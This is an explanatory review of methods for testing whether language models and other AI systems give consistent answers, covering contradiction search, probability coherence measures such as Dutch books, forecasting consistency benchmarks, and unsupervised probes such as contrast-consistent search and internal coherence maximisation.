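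This leaves the original three statements. The number of questions grows roughly as k log N, where N is the number of claims and k is the size of the contradiction. One contradictory triple among 30 claims could be any of 4,060 triples, so any method that asks yes-or-no questions about subsets needs at least 12 questions in the worst case. Once QXR has found the contradictions, it chooses a small set of claims that includes at least one from each contradiction. Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard, so QXR uses an approximate method.

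The next table shows the share of valid claims that each method kept. He and colleagues built the test sets from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER.

| Model used as judge | VitaminC, direct | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, direct | FEVER, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.7% | 95.7% | 90.1% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.4% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.0% | 99.0% | 82.1% | 98.0% |
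| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.6% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 60.3% | 97.8% | 78.0% | 99.0% |

QXR usually kept more of the valid claims, and for most judges a similar share of the claims it kept were valid. On FEVER, though, Opus 4.6 did slightly better when it chose the claims directly. In a third test, on conflicting search results, QXR helped four of the five models overall but slightly lowered Sonnet 4.5's combined score.

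VitaminC is a weak test of global consistency because every contradiction that He and colleagues planted in it involves just two claims. Checking all 435 pairs in a set of 30 claims could in principle find these contradictions, but the researchers didn't run that comparison. Their results show that QXR is good at locating contradictions, but not that it finds the kind that pairwise checks miss.

### When the judge is wrong

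QXR depends on the model's verdict at every step. If the model wrongly labels the full set consistent, the search never starts. If it wrongly detects a contradiction, QXR may remove a claim that conflicts with nothing. He and colleagues asked each question only once, so they didn't measure how much repeating questions would help.

Song and colleagues warn that checking more pairs can also make false alarms almost certain. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of pairs and its errors are independent. If it checks all 435 pairs in a consistent set of 30 claims, it has about a 99% chance of reporting at least one contradiction. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is still 35%.

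Asking a model the same question several times reduces random errors but not mistakes it makes every time. In *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), a language model judged whether one statement followed from another, voting five times on each of 111 checks. All five votes agreed in about 86% of the checks, and using one vote instead of five would have changed 4% to 7% of the verdicts. These figures measure the model's stability, and the paper notes that they don't show whether its verdicts were correct.

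Some systems ask fewer questions by inferring answers from earlier ones, which can hide the judge's mistakes. Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, give the example of deciding which records in a database describe the same publication. Suppose records A, B and C all describe the same one. The judge correctly matches A with B but wrongly answers that B and C are different. The system then infers that A and C are different and doesn't ask. Two of the three final answers are wrong, but all three are consistent with each other. If the system had asked about A and C and got the right answer, the three answers would have contradicted each other and exposed the mistake.

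The number of pairs that a wrong answer affects depends on the order of the questions. Suppose 51 records all describe one publication. If the system first compares one record with each of the others, it needs only 50 questions, and one wrong answer separates a single record from the other 50, which makes 50 of the 1,275 pairs wrong. If it instead compares each record with the next in a chain, it also needs 50 questions, but a mistake in the middle splits the records into groups of 25 and 26 and makes 650 pairs wrong. By Gui and Shen's formula, when mistakes are rare, the first order produces about twice as many wrong pairs as asking all 1,275 questions, and the chain produces about 17 times as many.

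For simple if-then rules, Gui and Shen prove that inferring answers adds almost no extra errors on average when questions are asked in random order and mistakes are rare. A wrong answer that would corrupt k facts does so only if the system asks that question before the questions about the other k − 1 facts, since a right answer to any of those would have settled it correctly. The chance of this is 1/k, so it produces one wrong fact on average. The result no longer holds when a rule needs two or more premises and many rules share one of them.

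## How can consistency be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

If two answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, nobody can check a forecast about 2028 until then. When a chess program outplays every human, people can see that it wins its games but can't reliably tell whether it judged a particular position correctly.

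Fluri and colleagues made this argument in 2023, expecting that AI systems might one day make many kinds of decisions better than people. Few such systems existed outside games at the time, so the researchers also tested language models on forecasts and legal decisions, where right answers are hard to establish for other reasons.

### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, gives each position a value from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues tested these values with four rules. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling shouldn't change the value, and neither should swapping the two sides' pieces. If a player has only one legal move, the value should be the same before and after it. The value should also stay about the same after the move the program recommends. The table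 shows how often two values that should have matched differed by more than each threshold.

| Rule | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The first row uses the largest difference across seven rotations or reflections of each board, which gives more chances to find a mismatch than the single comparison in the other rows. Large differences were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is about 180. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but after that move it gave Black no chance.

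Searching eight times as many positions before each judgement cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Random sampling missed many of the worst failures. When Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies positions to increase the mismatch, the share of differences above 0.75 rose from 0.01% to 0.09%.

They then gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 a set of 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 versions. Forecasts for an event and its negation had to add up to 100%, and paraphrases had to get the same forecast. Some quantities can only move in one direction, so a forecast of the men's 100-metre record couldn't get slower in later years. The last rule was Bayes' rule,

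P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A),

which holds because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. The table gives the share of tests with a violation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Negation | Paraphrase | One direction | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.6% | 30.8% | 42.0% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | 10.9% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, prompted to consider the negation | 2.9% | 17.3% | not tested | 68.6% |

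The Bayes column isn't comparable with the others. Its score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 was enough to count, whereas the forecasts for an event and its negation had to add up to 20 points more or less than 100%. Still, GPT-4 improved least over GPT-3.5-turbo on Bayes' rule, and that comparison uses the same scale for both models.

Random variation explained only a small part of the paraphrase result, because asking the identical question four times produced less than a fifth as many large violations as paraphrasing it did. In the last row of the table, GPT-4 was prompted to write down the opposite question and answer both together. This helped with negation but not with the other rules, so training a model to pass one check may not make it more consistent in general.

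One legal test used the rule that a worse criminal record shouldn't make bail more likely. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo about 1,560 suspects and then altered their records. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. They also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. It rarely changed its verdict when they paraphrased a random fact of the case, but half of its "no violation" verdicts flipped when they paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily.

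Fluri and colleagues warn that a model can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Their method assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. But if a government acts on a forecast of a food shortage, it may prevent the shortage. Two forecasts that seem to conflict could therefore each be right in the situation that results from making it.

### Coherent probabilities

We can measure how inconsistent a set of forecasts is by treating the probabilities as prices and calculating the profit a trader could guarantee. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.7 to its negation. A trader who sells a bet on each, with a payout of $1, receives $1.20 at those prices. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the trader pays $1.00 and is certain to gain $0.20. If the two prices added up to less than $1, buying both bets would guarantee a profit.

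A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit against someone's stated probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, rely on Bruno de Finetti's 1937 theorem that a finite set of forecasts is coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against it. The theorem covers every law of probability, so a tester who knows how the events are related doesn't have to choose which laws to check.

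Coherent forecasts can also be described geometrically. We can write each possible outcome as a list of ones and zeros, for true and false. For an event and its negation, the outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these two points, which form the straight line between them. For A, B and "A and B", the possible outcomes are (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the coherent forecasts fill the solid shape with those four corners.

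The point (0.5, 0.7) lies off the line. The nearest point on it is (0.4, 0.6), at a distance of

√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14.

Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, measures incoherence by this distance. Andrews and Sarkar use the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee when the payouts of all the bets add up to one dollar. In the example this is $0.10, since selling half of each bet halves the profit. They prove that their measure also equals the smallest amount *x* for which the forecasts can be made coherent without changing any of them by more than *x*. Here, moving both forecasts by 0.10 makes them coherent, and moving each by less would not.

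Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a trader who can move the model's prices. If the trader moves the price of an event from p to p′, the gain is log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The arbitrage measure is the largest total gain that the trader can guarantee by choosing new prices. For forecasts p and q of an event and its negation, it is

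−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

In the example, the trader moves the prices to about 0.396 and 0.604 and gains 0.043 whatever happens. The new prices are coherent and close to the 0.4 and 0.6 found using distance. The next table compares the measures on three pairs of forecasts.

| Event, negation | Sum | Profit per dollar of payouts | Distance | Arbitrage measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.010 |
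| 0.50, 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.043 |
| 0.89, 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.057 |

The sums of the first and last pairs differ from 1 by the same amount, but the arbitrage measure is more than five times as high for the last pair because the logarithm gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Someone who insures against rare disasters would probably prefer this measure, since forecasts of 1% and 11% imply very different premiums.

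Paleka and colleagues also propose a "frequentist" measure, based on an imagined forecaster that simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs. This forecaster would be slightly inconsistent by chance, so they calculate how many standard deviations the model's forecasts are from what the imagined forecaster would report. For both measures, they count a check as failed if the forecasts are at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%.

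### Ten checks on forecasts

Paleka and colleagues needed many groups of related questions to test language models. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had a language model write 2,621 more from news articles. They used 1,000 of the generated questions to compare consistency with accuracy. All the events took place after the models' training data ended but before the study, so the researchers could score the forecasts.

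GPT-4o then combined these base questions into groups, for example by writing the negation of a question or joining two questions with "and". Combining questions at random produces odd questions, such as what a space company will be worth if a country's rice harvest grows, so the researchers had a model rate how relevant the questions were to each other and kept the 200 best combinations for each check. They used another model call to reject groups that didn't have the intended logical structure.

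The table lists the ten checks, where p is the model's forecast and "B | A" means "B, given that A happens". The correlations are between inconsistency, as measured by arbitrage, and the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The last column shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini failed each check on the questions from forecasting sites.

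| Check | Rule | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news | o1-mini failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(A reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% |
| Consequence | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% |
| And-or | p(A) + p(B) = p(A or B) + p(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% |
| And | p(A) + p(B) − 1 ≤ p(A and B) ≤ the smaller of p(A), p(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% |
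| Or | the larger of p(A), p(B) ≤ p(A or B) ≤ p(A) + p(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% |
| But | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% |
| Conditional | p(A) × p(B \| A) = p(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Two conditionals | p(A) × p(B \| A) × p(C \| A and B) = p(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% |
| Expected evidence | p(A) = p(A \| B) × p(B) + p(A \| not B) × (1 − p(B)) | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% |
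| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The overall correlations were higher with the frequentist measure, at 0.85 and 0.66. Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the relationship. For comparison, the researchers also correlated the Brier score with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Those correlations were 0.55 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on those from news, so consistency predicted forecasting accuracy better than MMLU did.

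The two checks that multiply conditional probabilities did best on both sets. One possible reason is that they are hard to pass with vague answers. A forecaster that always answered 50% would pass seven of the ten checks but fail both of these, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. It would also fail the "but" check. But the study compared only eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and left out forecasters that did worse than a constant 50%. With so few forecasters and so many correlations, some of the high ones may be due to luck.

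### Does correcting the forecasts make them more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that corrects itself. For each question, it generates a related question such as the negation, gets GPT-4o-mini's forecast for both, and returns the price that the imaginary trader would set. The corrected forecasts can still be inconsistent. Suppose a question gets 50%, its paraphrase 60%, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 70%. Correcting the first forecast against the second gives about 55%, and correcting the second against the third gives about 65%, so the first two still disagree. Repeating the correction up to four times brought negations and paraphrases closer to agreement, but each repetition needs many more model calls.

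The corrected forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for correction, but not reliably on the others, and its forecasts didn't become reliably more accurate. This may seem surprising, because Kotawala gives a proof that moving a set of forecasts to the nearest coherent point always reduces its total squared error. For a coherent set of outcomes,

total error after ≤ total error before − distance².

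We can check this on the forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7, which become 0.4 and 0.6.

| Squared error, before → after | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the event | 0.25 → 0.36 | 0.25 → 0.16 |
| Forecast of the negation | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.09 → 0.16 |
| Total | 0.74 → 0.72 | 0.34 → 0.32 |

The total falls by 0.02, the square of the distance, whether or not the event happens. But if it does happen, the forecast of the event itself gets worse. The guarantee applies to the group of questions as a whole, whereas a user usually cares about one of them.

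The gain is also small. If forecasts of events and of their negations are equally accurate on average, each set gets half of the total reduction in error. For a pair of forecasts that add up to 110%, that half is 0.0025, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0.25. Paleka and colleagues' experiment with a single small model could easily have missed an improvement of that size.

Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks based on 900 questions about events through 2028, on topics such as politics, science and economics. They call the set a working prototype. Testers can measure forecasters' consistency on it now and, once the outcomes are known, see whether the forecasters that were more consistent years in advance were also more accurate.

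### Combining forecasts from several models

Some AI systems divide a problem among several models, each of which receives only its own part. Kotawala used four models to forecast which sector would produce the largest US stock market launch by an AI startup in 2026. Each model received only one of the four options (infrastructure, model developers, applications or other) and gave the probability for it. The four forecasts added up to 250% rather than 100%. No model had contradicted itself, but the combined forecast was 0.75 away from the nearest coherent one.

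Kotawala proves that when a rule links one model's questions to another's, some forecasts that are coherent separately will break that rule when combined. The repair is to replace the combined forecast with the nearest coherent one. When the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to more than 100%, this usually means subtracting the same amount from each, so here each sector loses 37.5 points. For rules about "and" and "or", a computer has to find the nearest coherent forecast by repeated adjustment.

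The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B. Kotawala made each model's forecasts coherent, then took each question's forecast from one of the four models at random. This produced 1,876 combined forecasts. They were incoherent in 94% of cases where the questions covered all the possible outcomes of one event, 66% of cases with negations, 43% of cases with "or" and 33% of cases with "and".

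These percentages overstate the problem because they count any difference, however small. If one model gives an event 60% and its negation 40%, and another gives 70% and 30%, a mixture that takes one answer from each is bound to be incoherent. For a negation, the two questions go to the same model a quarter of the time, so even if the models always disagreed, only about 75% of the mixtures would be incoherent. The average distance is more informative. It ranged from 0.058 for "and" to 0.118 for complete sets of outcomes.

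Disagreement between different models caused only part of the incoherence. When Kotawala used four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of different models, between 22% and 60% of the average distance remained, depending on the rule. With four stronger models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick), the average distance on complete sets of outcomes fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 97.8% of the combined forecasts were still incoherent to some degree. GPT-5.5 ran without reasoning in this test.

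Kotawala compared the repair with three other methods. Giving each model search results slightly raised the average distance, from 0.260 to 0.283. Telling the models about all the possible outcomes reduced it to 0.066. Having another language model combine the forecasts reduced it from 0.214 to 0.028 on a larger set. The repair removed the incoherence entirely, but Kotawala had supplied it with the rules linking the questions, which the other methods had to work out from text. A reasoning model that could consult the others without limit also produced coherent forecasts in all 200 trials, but it used nearly seven times as many calls.

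The repair made forecasts slightly more accurate. Average Brier scores improved by 0.0137 for negations, 0.0076 for "and" and 0.0048 for complete sets of outcomes. They got worse by 0.0027 for "or", which could be due to chance. By the inequality above, the repair can't increase the error if the recorded outcomes are coherent, so Kotawala suspects that some of the recorded outcomes for "or" questions are not.

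Kotawala reports an overall improvement of 0.018, although the figures for the four rules average only about 0.006, possibly because one figure adds up the errors within each group of questions while the other averages them. The benefit depends on how people use the forecasts. The repair made almost no difference to bettors whose strategy already corrected incoherent probabilities.

### Tests of newer models

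Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for probabilities about a stock's return the next day. The prompt gave the previous 60 days of returns without naming the company. They divided possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that can be built from them, such as "in one of the two middle ranges", in separate sessions. In one case, a model gave the two middle ranges 40.00% and 38.33% separately, but 81.67% together. A bettor could buy the first two bets at those odds, sell the third, and make a certain profit.

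The average guaranteed profit per dollar of payouts ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores covered a much narrower range, from 0.197 to 0.216, perhaps because daily stock returns are hard for any model to predict. The models ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The newest models weren't the most coherent, but every model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, so the comparison may partly reflect how much each one reasoned.

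GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way in all five runs, so random variation can't explain most of its incoherence. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt increased the incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The remarks that increased it most were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and one about a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. When the model answered all 14 questions together, its forecasts were almost perfectly coherent, so it could apply the rules when it saw the related questions. People who ask about a single event won't get that benefit.

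The researchers also asked for forecasts of a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. Guaranteed profits were 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, more than three times those for next-day forecasts. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the longer-range forecasts until those days arrive.

To find out whether incoherence points to individual mistakes, we need cases with known answers. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, constructed such cases for seven models. In one, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and each source is either careful or careless. From the sources' records, the probability that one of them is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if that source is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. By the law of total probability, the overall chance is

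0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call, then compared the model's direct answer with the result of combining its other answers. The table gives the gap in log-odds, or log(p/(1 − p)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The last two columns give the average error of the direct answer, also in log-odds, when the gap was small and when it was large.

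| Model | Average gap | Error, gap up to 0.1 | Error, gap over 0.5 (cases out of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.56 (2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.65 (4) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 (16) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.15 (20) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.41 | 1.68 (25) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.85 (26) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.89 (32) |

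For every model, answers with a large gap were at least twice as inaccurate as those with a small one. Potash points out that this is partly automatic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The gap also doesn't show which estimate to trust. When it was large, Gemini's direct answer was usually worse than its combined answer, while the reverse was true for DeepSeek and Claude Haiku. The two most coherent models rarely had large gaps, so checking for them would catch few of those models' mistakes.

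Asking some of the questions in three wordings separated unstable answers from lasting contradictions. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from changes in wording, so averaging several answers should reduce it. Much more of Gemini's gap remained across all three wordings. Longer reasoning didn't make answers more consistent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and when a change in wording led a model to reason for longer, the gap didn't consistently shrink or grow.

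A more coherent system isn't always more accurate. *Probability Contracts* (Chen and Li, 2026) used 1,000 artificial cases with exact probabilities to compare two specialised systems, Kev and Jev. Kev is a small language model with an added component for choosing among options, and Jev is a commercial service. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, but Kev's totals were off by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.09 for Jev. Yet Kev was slightly more accurate overall when tested with a different question format, which asked for the probabilities of all the outcomes at once. Each system was more accurate in four of the eight types of case.

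## Does consistency show that the answers are true?

Although a contradiction shows that at least one answer is false, answers that are all false can still be consistent. Lin and colleagues describe an imaginary world in which every country is at the North Pole and covers exactly one square metre. A model's answers could match this world without contradicting one another, for example by giving Brazil and Japan the same location and the same area.

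### How false answers pass every check

A single false premise can produce many false answers that agree. Suppose a model has learned that a company was founded in 1985, when the right year is 1975. It will answer that the company is younger than one founded in 1980, that it was 15 years old in 2000, and that it turned 25 in 2010. All three answers are wrong, but checking them against each other with logic or arithmetic will not reveal the error.

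A model can also be consistently wrong because it has learned a common misconception. For example, it can affirm in every wording that people use only 10% of their brains, deny the negation, and deny that the claim is a myth. A model that always reverses east and west, as in the example of misread longitudes, also passes consistency tests.

Consistency rules out many possible sets of answers, but it doesn't show which of the remaining sets is true. Twenty events form 190 pairs, so there are about 10⁵⁷ possible sets of answers about which event in each pair came first. Only about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these sets contain no loops, and only one of those gives the true order.

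### When agreement is evidence

Consistency is evidence of truth if wrong answers are less likely than right ones to be consistent. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of questions right, and its right answers always survive a consistency check. If its wrong answers survive with probability *s*, then the share of surviving answers that are right is

a / (a + (1 − a)s).

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and all its right answers pass the check. Then 88% of the answers that pass are right if a fifth of the wrong ones also pass, but only 62.5% are if nine-tenths do. If every wrong answer passes, passing doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. A consistency test is therefore better at catching guesses, which tend to change from one attempt to the next, than misconceptions, which tend to stay the same.

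Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, measured how well stability separates right answers from wrong ones. They tested 16 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six benchmarks. Before each question they added a sentence, written by GPT-4.1, that was on the same topic but should not affect the answer. For example, they put "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before a sum about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace.

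They collected 30 answers to each original question and 30 with added sentences, then calculated

C3 = 1 − D(original answers, answers with added sentences).

D is a distance between the two collections of answers, scaled from 0 to 1. C3 stands for cross-contextual consistency, and a score of 1 means the added sentences did not change how often the model gave each answer.

The table gives the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, averaged over the 16 models. Guessing would give 0.5. The other columns use agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt, agreement across paraphrases, and the model's own statement of its confidence.

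| Benchmark | C3 | Repetition | Paraphrase | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
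| MMLU (school statistics) | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3 did best on every benchmark, though its lead over plain repetition was small on several. On SimpleQA, where most models do badly, the C3 score differed from the share of right answers by 17 points on average, compared with 39 points for the repetition score.

The added sentences could have changed the results by giving hints or causing confusion. Wu and colleagues checked this on the statistics questions and found that the number of right answers rose about as often as it fell. This rules out a general bias in one direction, but individual sentences may still have helped or misled.

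C3 was a poor guide on the statistics questions. For nine of the 16 models it scored below 0.55, barely better than guessing, and for four models plain repetition did better. Wu and colleagues found a group of statistics questions on which the models were stable but usually wrong, and suggest that these questions trigger shared misconceptions. If so, the formula above explains the weak result, because a consistency test can't distinguish wrong answers that never change from right ones.

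Some of the stable errors may have come from a fault in collecting or grading the answers. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got about 15% of the CommonsenseQA questions right in the repeated samples, which is worse than guessing among five options. But it seems to have got about three-quarters right when it also had to state its confidence.

### Models, questions and individual answers

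A consistency score can predict which models are more accurate, which of a model's answers are more reliable, or which of two conflicting answers is right. A score that predicts one of these well may not predict the others well.

Suppose Model 7 gets 90% of questions right and gives stable answers to 90%, while Model 8 gets 50% right and gives stable answers to 50%. Suppose also that within each model, stable answers are no more likely to be right than unstable ones. A buyer could use the consistency scores to pick the more accurate model, Model 7. But a user of Model 8 couldn't use stability to decide which answers to trust, because half of its stable answers are right and so are half of its unstable ones.

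The strong correlations between operadic consistency and accuracy were measured across models. The C3 figures in the table were calculated across questions for each model and then averaged, so they are more useful to someone who has already chosen a model and wants to know which answers to check.

Neither kind of evidence shows which answer is right when a model answers the same question differently. If a model dates an event to 1969 in some contexts and 1971 in others, a low C3 score suggests only that the answer is unreliable. Choosing the most common answer barely changed GPT-4.1's accuracy in Faghih and colleagues' test.

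### Searching for truth inside a model

If true answers are consistent, perhaps we can find what a model knows by looking for consistency inside it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, with a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They wanted to recover a model's knowledge without gold labels, even when its output was false.

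CCS works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each yes-or-no question, the researchers made two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the activations for each. To remove the effect of the final word, they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from those of each "Yes" statement, and did the same for the "No" statements.

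They then trained a probe, a small formula that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" statements, training minimises the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With this term alone, the probe could give every statement a probability of 0.5. The confidence term on the right penalises that solution.

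| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are opposite answers to the question, and both get a perfect score, so CCS doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both directions and reported the higher accuracy, which uses a little information from the gold labels. They also suggest that statements joined by "and" could settle the direction without labels. Suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. Reversing all three answers makes "A and B" true but A false, which is a contradiction.

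CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on gold labels. These averages cover five models, because a sixth had already been trained on most of the datasets. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

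These results show that CCS can find something that often matches the truth, but not that consistency is the reason. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the same condition perfectly. For example, let h be 1 for questions with more than ten words and 0 for all others, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the total penalty is zero, even though this probe answers "yes" or "no" based only on the question's length.

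They also proved that any probe can be converted into one that gives an arbitrary set of answers without changing the penalty. The conversion replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the old and new answers differ. The proof uses a corrected confidence term that treats probabilities near 0 and 1 alike.

The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that any of them is simple or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They split a set of film reviews in half at random and added the word "Banana" to one half and "Shed" to the other. In many runs, the probe perfectly separated the reviews by the added word, and its accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance.

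In a more realistic test, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and added her opinion of each review, again chosen at random. CCS learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Two standard methods that look for the largest differences in the activations, without any rule about negation, behaved similarly. This suggests that CCS finds the most prominent feature left after the "Yes" and "No" are removed, and that the consistency term has little effect on which feature it finds.

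*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the same weakness. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the statements and relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge. The paper proposes grouping similar activations and subtracting each group's average from the activations in that group, so that a distraction such as Alice's opinion has less influence.

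### Training a model on its own labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added another requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, looks for labels that a model can predict from one another as well as labels that don't conflict. The model then trains on the labels it has produced. For a set D of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

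U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions).

The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high when the model assigns a high probability to each label given all the others. The constant α sets the weight of mutual predictability relative to contradictions.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label the model assigns the highest probability, and changes other labels if they now conflict. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, so that it doesn't get stuck early.

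Predictability can distinguish between two equally consistent sets of labels, which CCS could not do. Suppose the model must label "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with both statements reversed. It would be logically consistent to label honesty and correct code as more harmless, or to label lying and hacking as more harmless. A model that has learned what "harmless" means will assign a higher probability to the first set of labels.

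The table compares models trained on four kinds of labels, except for the CCS column, which shows the accuracy of the best probe.

| Task | Gold or human labels | Model's own labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (is this solution right?) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA (is this claim true?) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca (which reply is better?) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
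| Blog posts (which author is male?) | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | not tested |

Each Alpaca training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four people. On the other tasks, the model's own labels worked almost as well as gold labels.

The blog task also shows that consistent answers can often be wrong. Five people labelled pairs of posts, and their labels never contradicted each other. But only 53.8% of their training labels and 60% of their test labels were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

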